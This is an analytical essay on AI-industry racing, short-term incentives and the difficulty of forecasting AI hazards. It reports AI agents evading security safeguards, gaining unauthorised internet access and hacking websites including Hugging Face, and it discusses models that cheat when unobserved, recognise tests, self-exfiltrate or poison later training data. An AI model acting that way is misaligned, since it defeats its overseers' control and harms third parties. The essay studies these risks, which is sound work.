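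The heads of the companies went further on 12 September, when Amodei published an essay in the morning arguing that developers need to pace AI. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that Elon Musk, Altman and Hassabis had all endorsed it by the evening. Musk had backed a call for a pause in 2023 but had not joined the industry's own calls for a slowdown since. According to *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026), Microsoft's Satya Nadella also agreed, but Nvidia's Jensen Huang had dissented two days before.

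Amodei wanted a slowdown, but he wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as American companies lead "authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party". An agreement among American companies would therefore end the race between them but not their race with China. Once they had used up their lead, his reasoning would justify speeding up instead.

According to Berkowitz, the former Trump official David Sacks challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down before any law required it. If they didn't, he wrote, their appeal would turn out to be "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to shape regulation for their own benefit.

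### When a company stopped by itself

OpenAI had already paused its model training once because of the Hugging Face break-in, Axios reports. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got round security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet.

These two decisions are good evidence for a failure of foresight. OpenAI had the same rivals the week before each incident as the week after, but afterwards it knew more about the danger. If competition had completely determined its choices, it would have carried on training. But the incidents also brought bad publicity and the threat of legal action, so OpenAI may have stopped partly to protect itself. A company that is willing to pause for a few weeks also may not be willing to pause for a year.

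On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model from November until at least January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei said the delay was for work on safety and security, and that no incident or credible concern about one had prompted it. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It will also experiment with waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making AI more capable.

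In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that a six-week delay in training postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The effect is small because the company's researchers keep working during the delay with the models they already have, and what they learn improves the next model when training begins. The group thinks its estimate is slightly low, but even tripling it would give only about a week.

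The 14-day wait could matter more if Anthropic repeated it for each new frontier model. Lifland expects that such waits throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a forecasting model from Lifland's group and finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

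Häggström had compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h, and had complained that Amodei's September essay proposed slowing only to about 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he changed the proposed speed to 85 km/h.

Still, one detail of the announcement fits the explanation based on rivalry well. Anthropic will wait 14 days on its own, but Amodei wants a law that would make every company wait 60 to 90. A company kept from waiting longer mainly by its competitors would do the same, accepting a wait four to six times as long if the others had to accept it too. The two numbers aren't equally reliable, though, because Anthropic will start waiting 14 days with its next frontier model and will have to wait 60 only if Congress passes the law.

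Amodei also opposes going further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and gives three reasons why it would be undesirable: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. The first reason is about a race, the second is a reason to take a deliberate risk, and the third is a forecast that would be a failure of foresight if it proved wrong. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely.

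Lifland draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the rivalry with China. He and his colleagues want the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. They would have it resume only if the negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race regardless. They think many years of slowdown are necessary to make the risk very small, and the American lead is much shorter than that. Their disagreement with Amodei is therefore more about how hard it is to make AI safe than about China.

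### A race to the top

Amodei also argues that competition can make companies more careful, which he calls a "race to the top". A company that develops a safety technique can publish it for others to use. Its responsible practices also attract good employees, which puts pressure on competitors to adopt similar practices. When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

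Such pressure could change the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, in which a company gains 1 by cutting corners if its rival is careful and 2 if its rival isn't. Suppose that when only one company is careful, it takes staff and customers worth some amount from the other.

| Value of the staff and customers who switch | Best choice if the rival is careful | Best choice if the rival cuts corners |
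|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Cut corners | Cut corners |
| 1.5 | Be careful | Cut corners |
| 3 | Be careful | Be careful |

With a value of 0.5, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. At 1.5 it becomes an assurance game, and at 3 each company is careful whatever the other does. So a race to the top can work for a precaution whose burden is small compared with the reputation it earns. It is much less likely to work for a long pause, which could make a company lose its place at the frontier. It also can't work for precautions that recruits and customers never hear about.

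The history of Anthropic's safety policy fits this pattern. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first version, and some companies have since built filters like Anthropic's against biological weapons. California, New York and the European Union now require frontier developers to publish such frameworks. Anthropic doesn't deserve all the credit, since the British government was also asking companies for safety policies in the autumn of 2023, before its AI Safety Summit. Companies could afford these precautions, and Anthropic says its filters came at a reasonable cost. But Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, which was potentially the most expensive part of the policy.

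Companies can also copy each other in weakening safety commitments. Ten months after OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements because of a rival, Anthropic made its own commitments depend on rivals. Nothing in Anthropic's explanation suggests that it was following OpenAI, but if the order of events is a reason to credit Anthropic's framework with inspiring later ones, it is just as much a reason to suspect that OpenAI influenced Anthropic here.

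Amodei admits that there is a tension in his strategy, since a company has more influence over others when it is in the lead, but staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that by competing at the frontier, Anthropic draws other companies into two races, one towards better safety and the other towards superintelligence. He thinks that is a bad bargain if even the best safety practices are far from good enough. He also notes Amodei's concession that a company in second place can still raise standards, which weakens the case for being first.

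### Trapped, protected or well advertised

*The MisAnthropic Statement*, organised by the non-profit Center for AI Safety, came out on 18 November, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public. It accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while it "races to build it first". According to the statement, the company uses "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public", has "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and has lobbied for self-serving regulation. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, including Nobel laureates and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Some signatories want AI development to stop, and others, such as Guillaume Verdon, are known for wanting it to go faster.

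Anthropic did weaken its pledge, but it published the new policy with a long explanation. The accusation about branding is harder to judge, because a company that needed money, staff and political influence would advertise its caution whether its concern for safety was sincere or cynical.

The possible motives can be compared by what each would lead a company to do. Companies that are sincere about safety but constrained by competition should support limits on everyone and stop alone only briefly. OpenAI and Anthropic have done roughly that since July. OpenAI's record over a longer period is less consistent, since Bores has complained that it resisted mandatory audits.

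A waiting period for models that advance the frontier slows the leaders most and gives everyone else time to catch up, so it is a poor way to protect established companies from newcomers. Anthropic's policy also recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary paperwork. Huxiu reports that some sceptics nonetheless see the petition as an attempt by former leaders to change the rules after falling behind. A more plausible self-interested motive is avoiding harsher rules. Berkowitz points out that in September, members of Congress were demanding action on AI and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to outlaw the most advanced systems. By endorsing a slower pace, the companies may have hoped to influence any rules that followed.

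The evidence is mixed on the theory that companies are trying to improve their reputations before selling shares. In an interview released on the day of the endorsements, Altman said that OpenAI wouldn't go public this year because it had too much safety work to do, which meant giving up a large amount of money for now. Anthropic did go public, raising more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Anthropic's warnings in July and September came before the sale and could have helped it. But the company announced the training delay eleven days after the sale, too late to affect the price the first buyers paid.

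Parekh, citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic's shares were about 8% higher in early trading on the day of the announcement, so it is hard to call the delay a great sacrifice by the shareholders. Investors may have expected it to cost little, or valued a reputation for caution more than the six weeks. They may also have been reacting to something else, since one morning's trading is weak evidence.

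The three motives can also coexist. An executive may be afraid of AI, glad that a new law would hurt a competitor and aware that caution looks good to investors. What OpenAI and Anthropic have done so far required so little sacrifice that any of the three motives could explain it. A much better test would be an expensive delay that a company kept to while a rival caught up, or one that outsiders discovered only later. Anthropic has begun to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, and they may be able to notice an unannounced delay.

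The first kind could come soon. Anthropic plans to produce a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Its postponed training run could begin that month. By then, its competitors will have had six weeks to gain on it, and if the safety work isn't finished, the company will have to choose between starting anyway and waiting longer.

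## Planning for the short term

When Anthropic decides in January whether to keep waiting, it will compare what it would lose now by waiting with a harm that might come years later. People who call AI companies short-sighted think the companies get this comparison wrong, but they can mean different things. Executives may be impatient and give any harm less weight because it comes later. They may expect to have changed jobs, or at least to have reported a good quarter, before the harm arrives. Or they may disregard people who haven't been born yet.

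### How much a later harm counts

The table shows how much weight four decision-makers would give a catastrophe that does 100 units of harm. With continuous discounting at a yearly rate r, 100 units of harm t years away count as 100 × e^(−rt).

| Decision-maker | Harm in 2 years | Harm in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Discounts at 3% a year | 94 | 55 |
| Discounts at 15% a year | 74 | 5 |
| Discounts at 3%, but ignores everything after leaving the job in 5 years | 94 | 0 |
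| Discounts at 3%, but ignores the half of the harm that falls on people not yet born | 47 | 27 |

Impatience greatly reduces the weight a developer gives to a harm twenty years away, but only modestly reduces the weight given to one two years away. A short tenure leads an executive to disregard harms that would occur after they leave, but doesn't affect how they weigh earlier ones. Ignoring future generations leaves the same fraction of the harm out of consideration whenever it happens.

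Impatience therefore explains little if people expect a catastrophe within a few years. If the risk in Hubinger's estimate is spread evenly over the decade it covers, someone who discounts future harm at 15% a year still gives it about half its full weight. Giving a risk half weight can change a close decision, but the company in the opening example bore only a tenth of the harm it could cause, which distorted its choice much more.

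The table shows a catastrophe as a single loss on a single date, but a catastrophe also ends everything that would have followed, and impatient people value that future less. Forty years of steady income are worth about 23 years' income today at a 3% discount rate, but less than 7 at 15%. So an impatient executive has less to lose even from a disaster next week, although this matters less if the rewards for taking the risk are also far in the future.

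### Managers and investors

Some of the best evidence on reporting periods comes from outside AI. In *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) surveyed finance executives at 401 firms. They emailed 3,174 members of a professional organisation and left paper questionnaires at a New York conference. About one in ten people replied, and 78% of those said they would give up some of their company's economic value in return for smooth earnings.

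Most of these executives thought they were choosing the lesser evil, because investors punish a missed target so severely. In the Fuqua School of Business' *Three of Four Financial Executives Willing to Sacrifice Shareholder Value*, Rajgopal said finance chiefs dislike the system but "are forced to play the game or risk losing their jobs". The problem is tenure and reporting, since even a patient manager would sacrifice value to meet a target if the alternative was being fired.

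Graham and colleagues acknowledge that surveys measure beliefs, which may differ from actions, and that the people who reply may not be typical. The executives were also willing to sacrifice only small or moderate amounts of their own company's future profit. The survey makes it plausible that a company would cut two weeks of testing to launch before the end of a quarter. It provides much less evidence about whether executives would accept a serious risk of destroying the company and killing people.

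Investors in AI companies care more about growth than about smooth earnings, so one slow quarter can hurt these companies more than it would most others. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter, and that prediction markets marked the company down about 4% in response.

On the other hand, Anthropic can afford a delay. Mowshowitz put its cash at $131 billion in October, and the shares it sold in November raised about $79 billion more. *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company has signed deals to spend $900 billion on computing in the coming years, including $70 billion in the next 12 months. Anthropic could pay next year's bills even if it delayed a model by several months, but it couldn't pay the rest without years of rapid growth. Contracts like these would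 put pressure on even perfectly patient managers. OpenAI will face public shareholders too if it sells shares next year, as it plans to.

### Voters and disasters

Governments could make companies wait, but politicians also plan for the short term. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending in 3,141 US counties with the results of five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. The president's party won more votes in counties that received more disaster relief. Spending on preparedness, such as flood protection, had no detectable effect on the party's vote.

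Yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented more than $7 of damage within a single four-year election cycle and about $15 in total. These are averages, and the next project would probably do less good. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent about $3 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness.

Impatience alone can't explain this. Even if the $7 arrived eight years later, a voter who discounted it at 15% a year would still value it at more than $2, which is twice the cost. Healy and Malhotra list several other possible reasons. Relief often comes as a payment to a particular person, while a flood wall benefits everyone a little. Nobody sees the damage that a flood wall prevented, and by the time it proves useful, another president may get the credit.

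Voters may like prevention but not notice it. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69% wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, and 20% wanted the reverse. Prevention kept its lead after people read arguments for both sides. The samples weren't random, but ballot measures on disaster prevention passed as often as other measures. *Preparation versus relief* (2021), a Washington University article, describes research by Bechtel and Mannino that attributes opposition to preparedness to missing information or misconceptions about its advantages.

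The problem of visibility applies well to AI. Voters can't see a catastrophe that a safety rule prevented, but they may well notice that the rule delayed a popular product. Other parts of the comparison are weaker. Floods happen often enough for voters to learn from them, whereas nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe. If people expected one before the next election, planning only as far as that election would not give politicians a reason to ignore it.

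### What safety is worth to people alive today

Safety from extinction is a public good across generations. People alive now pay for it, but most of those who benefit haven't been born yet, so they can't vote or help pay. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have emphasised how many future people there could be, and MacAskill and Tyler John have proposed political institutions to represent them. If neglect of future generations were the main reason for underspending on safety, current spending should look about right to someone who cares only about people alive today.

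Jones tested this in a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). The paper starts with the $10 million that US agencies typically use as the value of a life when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US GDP per head.

How much to spend also depends on how far spending can reduce the risk. In Jones's baseline case, there is a 1% risk of extinction ten years from now, and spending can at most halve it. Spending a whole year's GDP would reduce the risk to 0.75%. Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. He then runs ten million simulations with different assumptions.

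| | Average best spending (share of GDP) | Simulations in which it is at least 1% | Simulations in which it is zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people alive today count, risk of 0–2% | 8.1% | 65% | 33% |
| A future population as large as today's also counts | 18.4% | 84% | 15% |
| Only people alive today count, risk of 0–10% | 20.7% | 87% | 13% |

These percentages look too high. Over ten years, the baseline policy would cost each person about 1.6 years of income. It would lower the risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only about 0.4 years of income at Jones's own value of life. The percentages appear to be too high because the March 2025 draft mixes units. The model measures spending against ten years of income but values a life at 180 of those ten-year units instead of 180 years of consumption.

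If the units matched, the baseline case would justify no spending. The 15.8% figure would be right for a risk of 10%, and a risk of 5% would justify 8.3%. Both risks are plausible. In a survey Jones cites of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

The case for more modest spending doesn't depend on the model. In slides from August 2025, Jones says that spending $100 billion a year, a third of 1% of US GDP, is easy to justify. That is about $280 per American, so a year of spending would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of death by 0.003 percentage points (e.g. from 1% to 0.997%).

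Other work reaches similar conclusions. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find that a planner who discounts at 3% a year would give up at least 10% of consumption to avoid the danger, even if the risk is as low as the AI researcher Yann LeCun estimates. They estimate that actual spending on AI safety research is close to 0% of GDP. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes.

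So neglect of the distant future can't fully explain the low spending. Strong impatience could, but only if the danger is far enough away. With matching units and a 10% risk ten years away, raising the discount rate from Jones's 1% to 15% would lower the best level of spending from 15.8% of GDP to about 0.5%. If the same risk were five years away, the increase would lower it only from 28% to 17%.

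Other explanations fit near-term dangers better. Companies would bear only part of the harm, which Jones calls a huge externality. Many people may also think the risk is tiny or that money can't reduce it much, and these are the beliefs that justify spending nothing in his model.

### Haste with and without rivals

Short-term planning and racing can both lead to a rushed launch, but patience does not always prevent racing. In the earlier worked example from *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where the hazard rate is constant above the safety threshold, the boundaries between racing and pacing are the same whether firms discount at 6% or 60%, because slowing down reduces profit and danger at the same time. Patience helps when the hazard rate keeps rising as firms move further past the threshold, since the worst consequences of racing then come later. Even then, patient firms will race if the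 danger is low enough.

Changing how rivals behave while leaving executives' incentives alone could help distinguish racing from short-term planning. If a common rule slowed every company, one that had been racing would gladly take the extra time for testing, while a short-sighted one would resent the lost revenue. Another test would be to leave the rivals alone and pay executives in shares that they couldn't sell for ten years. This should make short-sighted executives more careful, but it would do little to restrain those who feared losing the market to a competitor, and might even make them hurry.

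The timing of a rushed launch is another clue to its cause. A rush to launch before the end of a quarter or a share sale suggests short-term planning, while one before a competitor's event, as with GPT-4o, suggests a race.

The companies' investments also suggest that they are not simply impatient. Ortutay notes that Anthropic is unprofitable under standard accounting rules, yet it has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing that will take years to pay off. A company could still be patient about profits and careless about later harm, especially harm to others, but that would be better described as indifference to outsiders than as short-term planning.

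### Companies designed for the long term

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, which pledge to balance shareholders' interests with the public good. The law professor Stavros Gadinis, quoted in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), says Twitter's directors could hardly have refused Elon Musk's generous offer for the company in 2022, even if they had thought he would be bad for public debate. If Twitter had been a public benefit corporation, they could have been required to consider more than the price.

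In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this status might lead some investors to pay less for Anthropic's shares. The company ended up selling them at $83, above its original range of $70 to $78. Investors may have been happy to pay for the mission, or may have expected it to cost them very little.

Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees hold a special share that gives them votes but no financial stake. This should keep them from worrying about the share price, but they directly elect only three of the seven directors. Other shareholders elect another three, and the founders hold 50.1% of those votes. The trust nominates the seventh director, but Ortutay reports that the appointment needs the consent of a committee that the founders are expected to control. The trustees therefore can't be sure of a majority unless the founders agree.

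The founders' control also has an advantage, because outside shareholders can't easily replace them after a bad quarter. The founders therefore have less reason than the finance chiefs in the survey to fear for their jobs. But this helps only if the founders want to be careful. Mowshowitz expects them to run the company more or less indefinitely, and thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety.

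These structures have almost no track record on catastrophic risk. The few public benefit corporations already on the stock market include the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, which are much smaller and pose no comparable danger. Anthropic was a public benefit corporation when it withdrew its promise to pause and when it delayed its next training run, and its legal form allowed both decisions without requiring either.

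Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests a concrete test for investors, which is whether the authority to pause a release survives a missed revenue target. Listing should make this easier to observe, because Anthropic must now publish regular financial results, but those results will also give investors a target to hold it to every quarter.

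## Why the dangers of new AI systems are hard to predict

A company with no rivals and no pressure for short-term results could still release a dangerous system if it didn't know the system was dangerous. Bias or bad organisation can cause that ignorance, but some would remain even in the best-run laboratory.

### Known, unsuspected and combined hazards

Some hazards are well known but hard to measure. Developers have worried for years that a model might help someone make a biological weapon, and they test for this before release, but they still can't say how large the danger is.

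Other hazards have not occurred to anyone. The physicist Michael Nielsen describes such dangers as latent in nature in *Which Future?* (2026). One of his examples is CFCs, chemicals used in fridges and spray cans for decades before chemists realised that they could destroy the ozone layer. Nobody can write a test for a hazard they haven't imagined, though they can leave a margin for error or begin with a small release. Leaded petrol, another of Nielsen's examples, fits less well because people already knew that lead was poisonous, though as Nielsen says, the critics won little support.

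Some hazards can also arise only when systems and institutions interact. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller harms from AI, such as disinformation, cyberattacks and economic disruption, slowly weaken markets and governments until a modest shock makes them collapse. No single release has to look catastrophic to the company that makes it. Testing models one at a time would also miss much of the danger, since twenty widely used systems form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. But Kasirzadeh's account is a hypothesis, and it leaves open how to tell whether a society is close to collapse.

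### Two bomb calculations

During the Second World War, physicists on the Manhattan Project asked whether an atomic explosion could set fire to the atmosphere. The heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing energy that would heat the surrounding air and spread the reaction across the world.

Such a fire could spread only if, at some temperature, the burning air gained more energy from fusion than it lost as radiation. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists assumed a rate about as high as they thought possible. Even at that rate, they calculated, the losses would be larger. In a 1946 write-up they acknowledged that the argument was complex and had little experimental support, and recommended further work. Hundreds of nuclear weapons have since exploded in the atmosphere without igniting it.

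In 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, but the actual yield was 15. According to Nielsen, the fallout seriously exposed more than a thousand people to radiation and killed a disputed number.

The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium. Lithium-6 produces tritium when a neutron hits it, and tritium is a heavy form of hydrogen that releases a great deal of energy when it fuses. The designers had counted on this, but they thought the lithium-7 would do nothing. A fast enough neutron actually splits lithium-7 into tritium, helium and another neutron. Most of the lithium in the bomb was lithium-7, so the explosion had far more tritium than planned, and extra neutrons.

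The designers had left out an entire reaction. Cautious assumptions like those in the nitrogen check protect against getting a number wrong, but much less against an omission like this. Suppose that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a million if a safety argument is correct. If there is a 1% chance that the argument has left out something important, and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it has, the overall chance is about one in 10,000, a hundred times higher. Almost all of that risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

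Castle Bravo shows that outstanding scientists can miss something basic, even with a well-tested theory and every reason to be careful. But people remember this failure and the earlier success because one answer was so badly mistaken and the other question was so frightening, so we can't use the two cases to estimate how often safety calculations about AI will be wrong.

AI developers know of no equivalent of the energy balance that would put an upper limit on what a model of a given size could do. This makes the nitrogen check less reassuring as a precedent, because the physicists could rely on laws they had tested elsewhere. However, a developer can run a new model thousands of times under restrictions before releasing it, which nobody can do with a bomb.

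### What training leaves unknown

A large model gets its skills from training rather than from developers programming them one by one. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model so that its outputs score better, first at predicting text and later at carrying out tasks. Developers can often predict the model's average error from the amount of data and computing power they use, but they can't work out from that average which skills the model will have.

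A steady improvement can also produce a sudden new ability. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a mistake in any of them ruins the result. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the whole task about 1% of the time. At 90% per step, it succeeds 12% of the time, at 95%, 36%, and at 99%, 82%. People who tested only the whole task would see almost no successes and then a jump. They could predict the jump by measuring the separate steps, but only if they already knew which task to worry about.

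A model's abilities can also grow after training. Bengio and colleagues write that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after training, such as letting a model use more computing power while it works out an answer. A test in January may therefore underestimate what people can do with the same model in June.

It is even harder to predict what a model will be inclined to do. Training rewards behaviour, and different inclinations can produce the same behaviour. A model that never cheats and one that cheats only when nobody is likely to check could get identical scores in training. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) notes a similar problem with the alignment benchmarks that companies publish. It is hard to tell whether a model scores well because it is well behaved or because training has taught it to do well on the benchmark.

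### What a clean test result is worth

A single success proves that a model can do something, but a failure may only mean that the testers prompted it badly, gave it poor tools or stopped too early. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task once in every thousand attempts, a hundred test runs will miss this about 90% of the time, but a million attempts by users would produce about a thousand successes.

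Testers also can't assume a model that fails an easy task will fail a harder one. Bengio and colleagues describe AI abilities as "jagged", because leading systems do well at some difficult tasks and badly at simpler ones, such as counting the objects in a picture.

Even an accurate test result applies only to the version of a model that was tested. Nielsen gives the example of Evo 2, a biological model that the Arc Institute trained on about 128,000 genomes. As a precaution, the institute left out viruses that infect humans, animals and plants, and the model was very bad at generating human viruses. But the institute published the model and its training code, and warned that further training might get around the precaution. Nielsen thinks it almost certainly would. He cites a group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, which spent only a few hundred dollars on further training to make an open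 language model far more helpful with pandemic agents.

Clean test results are still evidence, and their strength depends on how often the tests would catch a real problem. Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that its model has a dangerous ability. If its tests would detect the ability 80% of the time, a clean result lowers that chance to about 5%. If they would detect it only 30% of the time, the chance falls only to about 15%. Companies may not know which detection rate is closer to the truth. In a review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, the evaluation organisation METR (2026) questioned how well alignment tests detect problems when models may recognise that they are being tested.

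### No earlier disasters to learn from

Aircraft designers learn a lot from crashes, but AI developers have no catastrophes to study. A long run of safe releases is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If each release carried a 3% risk of catastrophe, the chance of a hundred releases without one would still be about 5%. That calculation assumes all releases are alike, but new models are usually more capable than old ones.

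Humanity's record of avoiding extinction will always be clean, because nobody would be left to record a failure. Physicists were able to correct their mistake about lithium-7 after the Castle Bravo nuclear test, but they could not have learned anything from a test that set fire to the atmosphere.

Smaller accidents can reveal some dangers that developers failed to predict. OpenAI, for example, paused training after its agents broke into Hugging Face, as described earlier. Such warnings are more useful if dangers grow gradually enough for a small accident to come before a large one, and if the two have similar causes. A company that fixed the cause of every small accident could still be unprepared for a disaster with a different cause.

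Policymakers therefore face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". If they act too early, they may be stuck with rules that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they leave society exposed to the dangers.

### How forecasters have done

The best record of long-range forecasts comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes its 169 participants, who included experts in particular fields and "superforecasters" with outstanding records of prediction. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

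Nobody can check those numbers yet, but 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities participants had assigned to what happened in AI.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
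| Its score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Anyone who expected slow AI progress in general would have got all four forecasts wrong, so these are not independent mistakes. The forecasters were too optimistic about green technology, so they were not simply sceptical about technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the real figure was 0.01 million.

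Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all the subjects. Individuals in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend, but everyone's combined forecasts were considerably more accurate than individual ones.

Forecasts over shorter periods have been more accurate. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for the best 2025 score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual best score was 40.7%. The median forecast was 12.6 percentage points too low on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, and 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking. One large miss proves little, but hacking is the skill with the clearest potential for harm of these three.

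The tournament's questions about more advanced AI have not been resolved yet. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Bostrom would say by 2030 that AGI exists, while the experts gave 9%.

Better forecasts of capability would not necessarily lead to better forecasts of harm. For a model to cause a catastrophe through misuse, someone has to try to misuse it, the company's safeguards have to fail, and society's other defences have to fail too. Suppose everyone agrees that a model will have the dangerous ability, but the probability of each of these three steps could be anywhere from 10% to 50%. The chance of catastrophe could then be anywhere from 0.1% to 12.5%.

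The tournament provides some evidence that the two kinds of forecasting are separate. The correlations between participants' short-term accuracy and their views on long-term risks were all close to zero. A government therefore can't settle the argument about extinction by asking whoever best predicted the benchmark scores. Only 38 questions have resolved so far, few of them about harm, so a link could still emerge when more resolve in 2030.

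### How far current assessments reach

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the models the company had on 15 July, including two used only internally. Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models to be low. Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's arguments supported a rating of "very low", but it chose "low" because of increased uncertainty.

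In October, METR published an outside review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the low rating was right, mainly because of the limits of what the models could do, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

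That is much weaker reassurance than the rating suggests. If a model is safe mainly because it isn't capable enough to do great harm, its safety is little evidence that a more capable successor will be safe. And a method that might not detect a higher risk could give the same reassuring result whether the risk was high or low.

The review was limited because Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could redact their review or veto its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers say they didn't change any of their conclusions during the process. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

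Mowshowitz describes a failure of monitoring at Anthropic. During an evaluation, the company's models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when the events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

Mowshowitz also objects to how Anthropic's argument treats unforeseen hazards. The company lists eight ways in which a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe, such as copying itself out of the company's control or poisoning the training data of later models, and explains why each is unlikely. Mowshowitz argues that because Anthropic prepared for those eight in particular, its success against them is weak evidence about a danger that isn't on the list. The list also covers only intentional harm, whereas he thinks most of the harm in OpenAI's incidents was a side effect of something else the agents were doing.

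Tests may be especially poor at warning of a sudden jump. Anthropic says one limitation of its assessment is that relevant abilities and inclinations "might change suddenly with scale". The choice of test also matters. On a general index of capability, one of Anthropic's internal models was only about a month of normal progress ahead of the company's previous best. But on a test of how well it could stand in for Anthropic's own researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for the earlier Mythos 5. Anyone who watched only the general index would have missed most of the change that mattered. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic built the model for internal research and neglected its general skills. Cotra thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead.

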